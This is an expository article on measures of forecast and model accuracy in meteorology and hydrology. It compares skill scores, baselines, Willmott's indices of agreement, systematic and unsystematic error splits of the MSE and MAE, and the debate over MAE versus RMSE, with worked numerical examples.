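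According to Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, meteorologists generally agree that the baseline should be whichever simple method is most accurate. Which one that is depends on how closely each day resembles the one before. Let ρ be the correlation between successive observations, and suppose that their mean and variance stay steady. As a fraction of the variance, the MSE is

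- 1 for climatology, the long-term average;
- 2(1 − ρ) for persistence;
- 1 − ρ² for the best blend of the two, which moves from the average towards the latest observation by the fraction ρ.

Persistence has a lower MSE than climatology when ρ exceeds 0.5. When ρ is 0.5, both have an MSE of 1 and the blend has an MSE of 0.75. A model with an MSE of 0.6 then has a skill of 0.4 against either simple method but only 0.2 against the blend. Murphy remarks that meteorologists had known about the blend for some 30 years but had hardly used it. One possible reason is that using it as the baseline lowers models' skill scores.

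Schaefli and Gupta built another baseline, a crude forecast of the Leaf River in Mississippi, by scaling rainfall to the river's total flow and delaying it by a few days. For 1948 this had an NSE of −0.90, because rain falls in bursts and rivers respond more smoothly. When they also averaged the rainfall over four days, the NSE rose to 0.54. The same simulated flows from a five-parameter model of the river scored 0.87 against the observed mean, 0.93 against the delayed rainfall and 0.72 against the smoothed rainfall.

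Forecasting centres sometimes set the baseline by rule. The Met Office hosts a verification standard for long-range forecasts whose core set includes the MSE of the forecasts, the MSE of climatology and the skill score that combines them. Schaefli and Gupta would let each study choose its own baseline, but they want the choice explained and justified, and they want a baseline whose strength any hydrologist can grasp immediately. The second request is harder to meet because a sophisticated baseline may need as much explanation as the model, so simple seasonal averages and persistence are still the best defaults.

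### Three methods at Baton Rouge

Legates and McCabe reported most of these scores together in their study of evapotranspiration at Baton Rouge from 1981 to 1983. Besides the Thornthwaite and van Bavel methods, they tested the Jensen-Haise method, which uses daily temperature and sunshine. The observations, which average 94 mm a month, are partly an estimate because they were calculated by multiplying evaporation from an open pan by 0.76.

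| | Thornthwaite | Jensen-Haise | van Bavel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, mm | 34 | 20 | 11 |
| RMSE, mm | 40 | 25 | 14 |
| Standard deviation, mm (observed: 36) | 64 | 54 | 33 |
| r | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| d | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| d1 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| NSE | −0.30 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| E1 against the overall mean | −0.14 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| E1 against monthly means | −2.32 | −0.98 | −0.05 |

Correlation does worst here because it rates Jensen-Haise equal to van Bavel, although the Jensen-Haise errors are nearly twice as large. All the other scores rank the methods correctly, with van Bavel first and Thornthwaite last.

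Thornthwaite's d of 0.82 suggests a decent model, but its NSE of −0.30 means that forecasting 94 mm for every month of the three years would have given a smaller squared error. The NSE is negative whenever the RMSE exceeds the standard deviation of the observations, and here the RMSE is 40 mm and the standard deviation is 36 mm.

The two scores disagree because their denominators differ. Thornthwaite's estimates swing nearly twice as widely as the observations, which enlarges the potential error in the denominator of d. Working back from the published scores, the average squared potential error is about seven times the variance of the observations, the denominator of the NSE. The exaggerated seasonal swings that make the method inaccurate therefore also account for much of its respectable d. The skill score is clearly the better guide here, because the estimates miss by an average of 34 mm,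 more than a third of the monthly mean.

The last row of the table uses the average for each calendar month as the baseline instead of the overall mean. All three scores are negative, and Legates and McCabe conclude that monthly means may predict better than any of the methods, even van Bavel's. They stress that this holds only for their data set.

For van Bavel it may not hold even there, because the monthly means come from the same three years. Each July observation makes up a third of the July mean, so its distance from that mean is exactly two thirds of its distance from the average of the other two Julys. Had Legates and McCabe predicted each month from the other two years, the baseline's absolute error would have been one and a half times as large, and the three scores would have been −1.21, −0.32 and 0.30. An average of only two years is unreliable, and a long record from other years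 would give a more accurate baseline, so a fair score for van Bavel probably lies somewhere between −0.05 and 0.30. Thornthwaite and Jensen-Haise score below zero either way. Ruzzante and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out each year in turn when they compute calendar-day averages.

Legates and McCabe's second example has 17 years of data, so this hardly affects it. They tested a model of monthly runoff in the East River basin in Colorado from October 1972 to September 1989. The model had a d of 0.95, an NSE of 0.82 and an E1 of 0.66. Against monthly means, its E1 was only 0.06, which they found statistically indistinguishable from zero, so almost all of its apparent success was in reproducing the seasons. Leaving each year out of the monthly means it is compared with would raise this E1 to about 0.12.

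Whether this is a serious failing depends on what the model is for. A water manager on the East River who has 17 years of records gains little from a model that only matches the monthly averages. Someone estimating evapotranspiration where nobody has ever measured it has no monthly averages, so a method that reproduces them is useful. A baseline is a fair comparison only if the user could have used it instead of the model. Such a baseline sometimes does better. Legates and McCabe cite 1995 work in which Willmott and Robeson estimated air temperature at places without a thermometer and found that climatology did better than traditional interpolation between stations.

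### The refined index and the quarrel over it

By 2011 the two schools had moved close together. Writing with Robeson and Matsuura, Willmott (2011) presented the refined index of agreement, dr, which uses absolute values and removes the forecasts from the denominator. The documentation of HydroErr, a Python package of error measures, gives both branches of the formula:

dr = 1 − Σ |Pᵢ − Oᵢ| / (2 Σ |Oᵢ − Ō|), when Σ |Pᵢ − Oᵢ| ≤ 2 Σ |Oᵢ − Ō|

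dr = 2 Σ |Oᵢ − Ō| / Σ |Pᵢ − Oᵢ| − 1, when Σ |Pᵢ − Oᵢ| > 2 Σ |Oᵢ − Ō|

For the six pairs, the errors sum to 12 and twice the deviations to 32. The first branch applies, and dr = 1 − 12/32 = 0.625. The doubled-and-shifted forecasts have errors that sum to 69, which calls for the second branch, and dr = 32/69 − 1 = −0.54. The second branch turns the fraction upside down so that the score approaches −1 as the errors grow and never passes it. (The manual for hydroGOF, an R package, prints this branch with the sign reversed. Anyone who copied the formula from there would give those forecasts +0.54.)

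The 2 links the refined index to the older one. The potential error in d1 is the sum of two distances. For a perfect forecast these distances are equal, so their sum is twice the observation's distance from the mean. The refined index uses that sum for every model.

This corrects a fault in d1, which can fall when a forecast moves closer to the observation. For a given set of observations, the refined index, dr, rises whenever the MAE falls. For example, moving the forecast for pair 2 from −4 to −0.5, closer to the observation, lowers d1 but raises dr from 0.625 to 0.64.

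Willmott and his co-authors argued that dr is "more rationally related to model accuracy" than other existing indices and flexible enough for many kinds of problem. They compared it with six others, including d, d1, the NSE and E1, by calculating the indices repeatedly on random samples, and reported that Legates and McCabe's index was the most similar to dr. Mahoney sees two advantages of dr over d and d1: it has a wider range and can be interpreted more directly in terms of the MAE.

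The similarity became the main point of the reply by Legates and McCabe (2013), in *A refined index of model performance*, a rejoinder with the same title as the paper it answers. On the first branch, dr contains the same ratio as E1, divided by two:

dr = 1 − (1 − E1)/2 = (1 + E1)/2

With an E1 of 0.25 this gives 0.625, as before. In their view, the new index adds no information over that range and is harder to interpret. A model that is only as accurate as the observed mean scores 0 on E1 and 0.5 on dr. Thornthwaite's method at Baton Rouge, which did worse than the mean, would have a dr of 0.43, and few readers would recognise that as a failure. They also object that the second derivative of dr is discontinuous, and it does jump where the two branches meet. This seems a minor complaint, because absolute error already has a kink wherever a forecast crosses its observation.

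Willmott, Robeson and colleagues responded in *Assessment of three dimensionless measures of model performance* (2015). They compared dr, E1 and the NSE algebraically and on many versions of a streamflow model for 1950 to 2005, with different parameter settings. They concluded that dr is the most broadly useful, followed by E1 and then the NSE.

The streamflow runs cannot show whether dr or E1 is the better measure. On the second branch dr equals (1 + E1)/(1 − E1), which also rises whenever E1 rises. For a given set of observations, dr, E1 and the MAE therefore always rank models in the same order, and a modeller would choose the same settings with any of them. The NSE can rank models differently because it uses squared errors. But Willmott and colleagues and Legates and McCabe both regard absolute values as easier to interpret, so the 2015 ranking of the NSE against the other measures was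 hardly in dispute.

The remaining disagreement is over where to put the zero and whether to have a floor. Legates and McCabe have the better case on the zero. Without further study, a reader can learn only how the model compares with a baseline from either score, and E1 shows this by its sign. The refined index also halves the differences between models that beat the mean. Jensen-Haise and van Bavel score 0.32 and 0.64 on E1, and would score 0.66 and 0.82 on dr. The London air-pollution models that scored between 0.80 and 0.84 on dr would have scored between 0.60 and 0.68 on E1.

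The floor is an advantage of dr when a modeller averages over many stations, and it can change which model scores higher. Suppose that model A has E1 scores of 0.5 and −5 at two stations, and model B has 0.1 and −3. B has the higher average E1, −1.45 against −2.25. When each score is converted to dr, A has the higher average, 0.04 against 0.03. Neither ranking is wrong, because the choice depends on how much differences between very bad forecasts matter. Hydrologists had also wanted a floor, and Mathevet, Michel and colleagues (2006), in *A bounded version of the Nash-Sutcliffe criterion for better model assessment*, proposed one for studies of large sets of river basins.

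A score can have a lower limit without moving its zero, however. In the R documentation on RDocumentation, the 2 in the formula for dr appears as a constant, c. With c set to 1, the first branch is E1, the branches meet at a score of 0, and the second still approaches −1 for very poor models. The six pairs would score 0.25 and the doubled-and-shifted forecasts −0.77. That version would have the limits Willmott wanted and the zero that Legates and McCabe wanted, but would lose the link with the older index of agreement.

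## Splitting error into systematic and unsystematic parts

An index of agreement or a skill score shows roughly how good a model's forecasts are, but not what is wrong with them. A modeller who wants to improve the model needs to know that too, because models with the same RMSE may need quite different repairs. Suppose three more forecasters had issued forecasts for the six winter days:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | MBE | RMSE |
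|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | −3 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Cold forecaster | −5 | −4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Timid forecaster | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 0 | 2 |
| Erratic forecaster | −1 | −4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 2 |

The cold forecaster only has to add 2 degrees every day. The timid forecaster gets the days in the right order but stays too close to the average of 1.5. Tripling each forecast's distance from that average would make the forecasts almost exactly right. The erratic forecaster is 2 degrees too warm on three days and 2 degrees too cold on the other three, and neither shifting nor stretching the forecasts would help much. The MBE is nonzero only for the cold forecaster.

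*Comparative Analysis of Phenology Algorithms of the Spring Barley Model* tests how well two versions of a crop model predict the dates when barley flowers and ripens. The modellers selected parameters by RMSE, then split the RMSE into systematic and non-systematic parts, because RMSE does not show the type of error, and knowing which type it is can matter for refining a model.

Rainfall estimates can have a small MBE and still have a large RMSE. In *Evaluation of IMERG and ERA5 precipitation products over the Mongolian Plateau*, Xin, Yang and colleagues (2022) compared seven data sets, built from satellite measurements or weather models, with daily readings from 110 stations for 2001 to 2018. The satellite product TMPA-3B42 overestimated total rainfall by only 0.6% but had the largest RMSE, 3.80 mm a day. (It covers only the stations south of 50° N, so its figures are not strictly comparable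 with the others.) The product with the smallest RMSE, 3.17 mm a day, overestimated the total by 25%. All seven overestimated light rain and underestimated heavy rain, errors that can cancel in the total. To look for the sources of error, Xin and colleagues used Willmott's 1981 method.

### A straight line through the forecasts

Willmott's method begins with a graph of the forecasts (vertical axis) against the observations (horizontal axis). Perfect forecasts would all lie on the line P = O. The modeller fits a straight line to the actual points,

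P̂ᵢ = a + m Oᵢ

by ordinary least squares, which chooses the intercept a and the slope m so that the sum of (Pᵢ − P̂ᵢ)² is as small as possible. The fitted value P̂ is what the model tends to forecast when the observation is O. Each error then has two parts:

Pᵢ − Oᵢ = (P̂ᵢ − Oᵢ) + (Pᵢ − P̂ᵢ)

The distance from the fitted line to perfect agreement, P̂ − O, is the systematic error. The distance from the forecast to the fitted line, P − P̂, is the unsystematic error. Squaring both sides and adding up over all pairs gives

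Σ (Pᵢ − Oᵢ)² = Σ (P̂ᵢ − Oᵢ)² + Σ (Pᵢ − P̂ᵢ)² + 2 Σ (P̂ᵢ − Oᵢ)(Pᵢ − P̂ᵢ)

The last term, the cross term, would spoil the split, because it belongs to neither part. It vanishes because of two properties of the least-squares line. The unsystematic errors sum to zero, since otherwise raising or lowering the line would improve the fit. They also sum to zero after we multiply each by its observation, since otherwise tilting the line would improve the fit. The systematic error equals a + (m − 1)Oᵢ, so

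Σ (P̂ᵢ − Oᵢ)(Pᵢ − P̂ᵢ) = a Σ (Pᵢ − P̂ᵢ) + (m − 1) Σ Oᵢ(Pᵢ − P̂ᵢ) = 0

Dividing what remains by n gives Willmott's split:

MSE = MSEₛ + MSEᵤ, where MSEₛ = (1/n) Σ (P̂ᵢ − Oᵢ)² and MSEᵤ = (1/n) Σ (Pᵢ − P̂ᵢ)²

*Consilience* (2017) builds a measure of fit on a similar split of scaled errors. It starts from the weaker argument that the expected value of the cross term is zero if the two parts are uncorrelated. With unscaled errors and a least-squares line, this assumption is unnecessary because the cross term is exactly zero in every data set, however small.

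For the six original forecasts, the products of the deviations add up to 32.5 and the squared deviations of the observations to 53.5. The slope is therefore 32.5/53.5 = 0.61, and the intercept is −0.41.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation, O | −3 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Forecast, P | 0 | −4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Fitted value, P̂ | −2.23 | −1.63 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.63 | 0.5 |
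| Systematic error, P̂ − O | 0.77 | 0.37 | −1.20 | −1.59 | −1.98 | −2.37 | −1 |
| Unsystematic error, P − P̂ | 2.23 | −2.37 | −0.80 | −0.41 | 1.98 | −0.63 | 0 |
| Squared systematic error | 0.59 | 0.14 | 1.43 | 2.52 | 3.93 | 5.64 | 2.37 |
| Squared unsystematic error | 4.99 | 5.64 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 3.93 | 0.39 | 2.63 |

The MSE of 5 is the sum of a systematic part of 2.37 and an unsystematic part of 2.63, so 47% of it is systematic. The two parts add up to the total only when averaged over all the days. On day 1 the squared error is 9, but the squared parts add up to only 5.58. On day 5 the forecast was exactly right, but each squared part is 3.93. These differences come from each day's cross term, and the cross terms cancel over the whole set.

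### Offset, slope and scatter

The systematic part combines two faults, and a little algebra separates them. The least-squares line always passes through the point where both variables have their mean, so we can write it as P̂ᵢ = P̄ + m(Oᵢ − Ō). Subtracting Oᵢ gives

P̂ᵢ − Oᵢ = MBE + (m − 1)(Oᵢ − Ō)

The deviations Oᵢ − Ō sum to zero, so squaring and averaging leaves no cross term here either:

MSEₛ = MBE² + (1 − m)² sₒ²

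MBE² is the squared offset. The second term is the proportionality error, which appears when the slope differs from one. With a slope below one, the model tends to forecast too high when the observation is below average and too low when it is above average. With a slope above one, it exaggerates the highs and lows.

For the unsystematic part, note that the variance of the forecasts is the variance of the fitted values plus MSEᵤ, again without a cross term. The fitted values have variance m²sₒ². Since m = r sₚ/sₒ, this equals r²sₚ², and

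MSEᵤ = (1 − r²) sₚ²

A reader can therefore work out the whole split from the two means, the two standard deviations and r, without seeing a single forecast. For the six pairs, MBE² is 1, the proportionality term is 0.39² × 8.92 = 1.37, and the unsystematic part is 0.44 × 5.92 = 2.63 (before rounding the factors). The same calculation tells the other three forecasters apart:

| Forecasts | MSE | Offset, MBE² | Proportionality | Unsystematic |
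|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original six | 5 | 1 | 1.37 | 2.63 |
| Cold | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Timid | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Erratic | 4 | 0 | 0.01 | 3.99 |

The doubled-and-shifted forecasts have an MSE of 141, of which the offset contributes 132 and the slope of 2 contributes 9. The unsystematic part is zero because the points lie exactly on a line.

Many authors report the square roots, RMSEₛ and RMSEᵤ, to return to the units of the variable. These roots do not add up to the RMSE, although their squares add up to its square. In the example, the roots are 1.54 and 1.62 degrees, which sum to 3.16, while the RMSE is 2.24. Dividing each root by the RMSE therefore overstates the shares, giving 69% for the systematic part and 72% for the unsystematic part. The true shares can be recovered from published values by squaring the roots and the RMSE before dividing.

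### What counts as systematic

Weather forecasters often use "systematic" in a narrower sense, for the mean bias alone. *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* (2025), which tests a model that combines physical equations with machine learning, divides the mean squared error at each of 4,608 grid points into the bias at that point and a "transient" remainder. Under this definition the six forecasts have a systematic share of 20% (1 out of 5) instead of 47%, because the damping of highs and lows goes into the remainder. Two papers can therefore report different systematic shares for the same forecasts and both be correct.

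The narrower split also works on skill scores. *Varda-single-1.0* (2026), a paper on a machine-learning model that forecasts Swiss weather on a 1 km grid, divides the model's skill into a systematic and a random contribution. The arithmetic follows from the fact that an MSE is the squared bias plus the variance of the errors:

skill = (MBE² of baseline − MBE² of model) / MSE of baseline + (error variance of baseline − error variance of model) / MSE of baseline

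The six forecasts have a skill of 0.44 against the observed mean. The first term is −0.11, because the forecasts are biased and the observed mean is not, and the second is 0.55. *Varda-single-1.0* cautions that a first term near zero means the model and baseline are about equally biased at that place, and both may be badly biased. On the paper's maps of air temperature, much of the skill on the floors of the major mountain valleys and across large parts of the lowland Swiss Plateau comes from smaller systematic error. The split doesn't show why the error is smaller, and the modellers had no clear explanation for the result on the Plateau.

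The same paper warns that the word "random" may be slightly misleading, since the random part can contain regular errors that show up only when one sorts the cases, for instance by time of day. The same applies to Willmott's version. Suppose the erratic forecaster was too warm on the three cloudy days and too cold on the three clear ones. Under Willmott's split, 99.7% of the MSE would still count as unsystematic, although a 2-degree adjustment for cloud would remove all of it. The straight line captures only the linear part of any relation between the error and the observed value. "Unsystematic" therefore means "not explained by this line", and a modeller should look for other patterns before concluding that the rest is noise.

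Duveiller, Fasbender and Meroni (2016), in *Revisiting the concept of a symmetric index of agreement for continuous datasets*, define the systematic part as the difference caused by known or discoverable factors, and the unsystematic part as the difference caused by noise or unknown factors. They say separating the two is useful because regression can in principle remove the systematic difference. That aim is reasonable, but a fitted line does not identify causes, as the cloudy days show.

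Duveiller and colleagues also object to using Willmott's line when neither data set is a trusted reference, for example when comparing vegetation measurements from two satellites. Least squares measures the scatter vertically, as if all of it came from P, so exchanging P and O changes the line and the shares. Mahoney's software credits Willmott but fits the observations to the forecasts. Duveiller and colleagues instead draw the line along the longest axis of the cloud of points and measure the scatter at right angles to it, which treats both data sets alike. Willmott's choice is easier to defend when comparing forecasts with good observations, because his measures treat the observations as free of error.

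### Two models of the wind

In 1985, Willmott and colleagues extended the split to winds by fitting a separate line for each component of the velocity and adding up the squared distances. They applied it to the rule of thumb and the statistical model for winds off Charleston, in the South Atlantic Bight. The statistical model was built from data for the springs of 1976 to 1978, which did not include the 1979 observations used in the test.

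| | Rule of thumb | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, metres per second | 7.63 | 5.45 |
| Systematic RMSE | 2.57 | 4.06 |
| Unsystematic RMSE | 7.18 | 3.63 |
| Systematic share of MSE | 11% | 56% |
| Unsystematic share of MSE | 89% | 44% |
| Index of agreement, d | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The statistical model is more accurate overall than the rule of thumb, but only because it has about half as much scatter. Its systematic error is larger, both as a share of its total error and in metres per second. Because of these shares, Willmott and colleagues expected re-specification to help the statistical model, whose linear faults most likely lay in the model itself, but saw little hope of improving the rule of thumb.

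The figures give an upper limit to what such repairs could achieve. If a modeller could remove all the linear error and leave the scatter unchanged, which is often impossible, the statistical model's RMSE would fall by a third, from 5.45 to 3.63, and the rule of thumb's would fall by 6%, from 7.63 to 7.18. The inference about the rule of thumb is therefore safer, because it doesn't depend on how well the repair would work. The index of agreement could not have supported either inference, because it does not distinguish between types of error.

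The published mean winds allow a rough division of the statistical model's systematic error. The observed winds averaged 2.0 metres per second from almost due north, while the model's winds nearly cancelled out, averaging 0.14 metres per second. The two mean vectors differ by about 2.1 metres per second, and the square of that difference is about a quarter of the systematic MSE. Slopes other than one account for the rest, which fits the other evidence that the model's winds vary too little. The plots show that the model reproduced the east–west variation well but not the north–south variation, so a modeller should probably start there.

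Some of the statistical model's remaining error may not be random either. Willmott and colleagues saw considerable correlation over time in its wind-speed errors and thought it might be possible to damp them. They gave bootstrap intervals for the other measures but not for the systematic and unsystematic errors, because those two are not independent of each other. The missing intervals hardly matter for a difference as large as that between 11% and 56%, but they would matter for two models at 45% and 55%.

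A poor model can have a high unsystematic share of error. In the wind study, the rule of thumb is the worse model but has by far the higher share, because its scatter is so large that its systematic error looks small by comparison. A high share is therefore not good evidence that the modeller has already removed the obvious faults. Shares of the MSE are useful for deciding what to work on, but comparing the scatter or offset of two models requires the errors in metres per second.

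### Splitting the mean absolute error

Willmott later became dissatisfied with splitting squared error. Robeson and Willmott argue that the MSE is a flawed measure of average error, so dividing it can misrepresent the kinds of error a model makes. In particular, they worry that a few outliers could lead a modeller to correct a systematic fault that the model doesn't have. They propose instead to divide the MAE into bias, proportionality and unsystematic parts.

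Absolute values don't split as squares do, so they use weights. They still fit the least-squares line, and then compute three quantities for each pair:

- b = |MBE|, the size of the overall offset, which is the same for every pair;
- pᵢ = |1 − m| · |Oᵢ − Ō|, the gap between the observation and the fitted line after removing the offset from the line;
- uᵢ = |Pᵢ − P̂ᵢ|, the distance from the forecast to the fitted line.

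Each absolute error is then shared out in proportion to these weights. The bias part of the MAE, for example, is

MAE_b = (1/n) Σ [b / (b + pᵢ + uᵢ)] · |Pᵢ − Oᵢ|

and the other two parts have pᵢ or uᵢ on top of the fraction. The three fractions for each pair sum to one, so the three parts always sum to the MAE. (If all three weights are zero, the forecast has no error, and one can leave the pair out of the sum.) For the six pairs:

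| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias weight, b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportionality weight, p | 1.77 | 1.37 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 1.37 | 1.05 |
| Unsystematic weight, u | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 1.98 | 0.63 | 1.40 |
| Size of error | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Bias part | 0.60 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Proportionality part | 1.06 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0 | 1.37 | 0.63 |
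| Unsystematic part | 1.34 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

On day 1 the weights add up to 5, so the bias part of the 3-degree error is 3 × 1/5 = 0.60. Over the six days, the MAE of 2 splits into 0.67 + 0.63 + 0.70. The first two parts are systematic and make up 65% of the MAE, compared with a systematic share of 47% for the MSE.

Robeson and Willmott prefer this version because the MAE is easier to interpret as an average error, and because all the parts are in the units of the variable and add up without square roots. Their split also separates bias from proportionality, which the traditional one combines. The formula MBE² + (1 − m)²sₒ² makes the same distinction for the MSE, however, which reduces this last advantage.

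Their most interesting reason is that a forecast with no error can still add to both parts of the MSE. The forecast for day 5 is exactly right and contributes nothing to any part of the MAE, yet it supplies 28% of the systematic sum and 25% of the unsystematic sum in the split of the MSE. That does look odd. The case for the older split is that the forecast was right by luck. The fitted line gives 2.02 for an observation of 4, and an unsystematic error of 1.98 degrees happened to make up the difference. If the forecaster corrected the cold bias by adding 1 degree to every forecast, day 5 would become wrong by 1 degree. Leaving such days out makes sense for describing the errors that users experienced, but a modeller deciding what to repair has some reason to count them.

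### How far the weights decide the answer

The weights are a convention, whereas the split of the MSE follows from the least-squares line. The convention has no effect on days when all three components of the error have the same sign. On day 6 the offset (−1), the damping (−1.37) and the scatter (−0.63) add up to the error of −3, so each keeps its size. On day 1 the offset made the forecast 1 degree colder, while the damping and the scatter made it 1.77 and 2.23 degrees warmer, for an error of +3. Robeson and Willmott scale the sizes of all three down by the same factor, 3/5, which attributes 0.60 degrees of the error to the offset, even though the offset reduced it.

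The scaling also explains why the bias part is 0.67 degrees when the absolute MBE is 1 degree. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of an error can't exceed b + pᵢ + uᵢ, so the bias part can't exceed the absolute MBE and is smaller whenever components partly cancel. Robeson and Willmott acknowledge this and advise modellers to keep reporting the MBE.

Other conventions would also give parts that sum to the MAE. Weighting by the squares of b, p and u gives 0.66, 0.62 and 0.72, which is almost the same split. Another convention is to remove the faults one at a time and record how far the MAE falls. Adding 1 degree to every forecast reduces the MAE from 2 to 1.67. Removing the proportionality error as well, so that only the scatter about the line remains, reduces it to 1.40. Bias then accounts for 0.33 degrees, proportionality for 0.26 and scatter for 1.40, and the systematic share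 is 30% instead of 65%.

So the bias part of the MAE does not show how much the MAE would fall if the modeller removed the bias, and in some cases the MAE would rise. Suppose five forecasts are perfect and one is 6 degrees too warm. The MBE and the MAE are both 1, but subtracting 1 from every forecast increases the MAE to 1.67, because it makes five forecasts worse and only one better. With the MSE, the part assigned to a systematic error does equal the reduction from removing that error. Adding 1 degree to each of the earlier six forecasts reduces the MSE by exactly MBE², from 5 to 4, and removing the proportionality error reduces it by a further 1.37. This is the strongest point in favour of the older split, and a modeller who wants to know how much a correction could reduce the error should probably use it, despite the MSE's faults as a measure of average error.

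Squaring exaggerates whichever part of the error is larger, so the older split, which uses the MSE, does not consistently understate systematic error. Robeson and Willmott argue, in their worked example of a river, that squaring inflates the unsystematic part and so makes the systematic part look too small. This is true when the scatter is larger than the systematic error, but the effect reverses when the scatter is smaller. Suppose a model is 4 degrees too warm on half the days and 2 degrees too warm on the other half, regardless of the observed temperature. The offset is 3 degrees and the scatter is 1 degree in either direction. The MSE is 10, of which 9 is systematic, a share of 90%, while the split of the MAE gives 75%.

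### The Colorado River before and after correction

The river in that example is the Upper Colorado at Lee's Ferry, Arizona. Tree rings grow wider in wet years, and a 2007 study by Meko and colleagues used them to estimate the river's annual flow for more than 1,200 years. *Bias Correction of Paleoclimatic Reconstructions* (Robeson, Maxwell and Ficklin, 2020) compared these estimates with the observed flow from 1906 to 2004, adjusted for reservoirs and irrigation. The estimates matched closely overall, but they were too low in 12 of the 13 years with a flow above 25 billion cubic metres, and in nine of those years they were too low by more than 2.5 billion.

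They corrected this with quantile mapping, which adjusts the estimates so that their whole distribution resembles that of the observations. High estimates can move up while middling ones move down. Robeson and Willmott later applied the new split to the same data, which allows a comparison of the two methods:

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, billion cubic metres a year | 2.12 | 2.05 |
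| Bias share of MAE | 4% | 3% |
| Proportionality share of MAE | 34% | 19% |
| Unsystematic share of MAE | 62% | 78% |
| Systematic share of MSE | 25.3% | 7.8% |
| NSE | 0.754 | 0.768 |

Both splits show that the correction reduced the systematic error, but the systematic part still made up 22% of the MAE and under 8% of the MSE. Robeson and Willmott take the 22% as a sign that high-flow estimates still need to be raised. The MSE figure suggests that little systematic error remained, which they consider too optimistic. The slope of the fitted line partly supports them, since it still showed some proportionality error after the correction. But the gap between the two percentages comes largely from the choice between squares and weights, and doesn't by itself show that a further correction would make the estimates more accurate.

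The first correction lowered the MAE by only 3%, from 2.12 to 2.05 billion cubic metres, although the proportionality part fell by nearly half, from about 0.72 to 0.39. Multiplying the MAE by the unsystematic share shows that the unsystematic part grew from about 1.3 to 1.6. The unsystematic part of the MSE also grew, by about 16%. Stretching the estimates to reach the high flows also increased their scatter. Robeson and colleagues note that a bias correction can change the unsystematic error substantially in either direction, and that the overall error here was virtually unchanged. A falling systematic share is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless the total error also falls. The evidence is weaker still in this case because the same 99 years were used both to set the correction and to judge it.

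A straight line also fails to describe the errors in the river estimates for the driest years. The estimates for the two driest, 1977 and 2002, were about 2 billion cubic metres too low, although with a slope below one we would expect them to be too high. Anyone who had looked only at the slope would have chosen a simple adjustment of the mean and standard deviation. Robeson and colleagues found that this adjustment somewhat improved the middle and upper part of the distribution but made the mismatch worse at the dry end.

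The correction mattered more to historians of drought than the small change in average error suggests. Flow in the driest 25 years of the reconstruction, from 1130 to 1154, averaged 84.0% of the modern mean before the correction and 77.9% after it. Over the 25 years, the difference adds up to 28.1 billion cubic metres, about a year and a half of the river's normal flow.

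## Mean absolute error or root-mean-square error

Robeson and Willmott split the MAE because they regard the MSE as a flawed measure of average error. Most forecasters disagree or have not considered the question. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, counted 109 papers in the 2008 volumes of four meteorological journals that scored forecasts with an average error measure. Of these, 98 used squared error or its root, and 19 used absolute error.

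### The case against squares

Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, call the RMSE an inappropriate measure of average error because it depends on three things: the average size of the errors, how much the sizes vary, and the square root of the number of errors. Two models with four forecasts each show the problem:

| | Sizes of the errors | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
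| Steady model | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Uneven model | 0, 0, 0, 7 | 1.75 | 3.5 |

The uneven model has the lower MAE, but its RMSE is much higher than the other model's because three quarters of its squared RMSE (9.19 out of 12.25) comes from the variance of the error sizes. The remaining quarter is the squared MAE.

The uneven model has all its error in one forecast, so its RMSE also reaches the upper limit, √n times the MAE. With 100 forecasts, an MAE of 1.75 is consistent with any RMSE from 1.75 to 17.5.

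Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura repeated the case against the RMSE in 2017 in the Earth-science magazine Eos, using monthly rainfall in South America. They estimated each station's total from the surrounding stations, leaving out its own observation. The RMSE exceeded the MAE by irregular amounts, with larger gaps at some stations near the equator, where rainfall is heavier and more variable. They concluded that the RMSE "erratically" overestimates average error, that comparing models by RMSE lacks merit, and that people who rely on the RMSEs in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports probably underrate climate models.

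They assume what they set out to show when they write "overestimates". An RMSE of 3.5 is too high only as an estimate of the MAE, which is 1.75. Their demonstration also works in reverse, since four errors of 3.5 have the same RMSE as the uneven model and twice its MAE. But their warning about readers is fair, because many people probably mistake the RMSE for the average size of the errors and so think the model is worse than it is.

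### The defence from normal errors

Chai and Draxler, two modellers at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, replied to Willmott in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?* (2014). They objected to dropping the RMSE but did not claim that it is the better measure in general.

Their main argument concerns errors that are unbiased and normally distributed. The RMSE then estimates the standard deviation of the errors, which determines their whole distribution. With an RMSE of 2 degrees, about 68% of errors are smaller than 2 degrees, 95% are smaller than 4, and about one in 370 is larger than 6. An occasional large error is therefore expected and is no reason to distrust the RMSE.

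To check how well this works, Chai and Draxler drew random errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, making five sets of each size:

| Errors in each set | RMSE, lowest to highest | MAE, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.65 to 1.48 | 0.57 to 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.81 to 1.10 | 0.65 to 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.00 to 1.05 | 0.78 to 0.82 |
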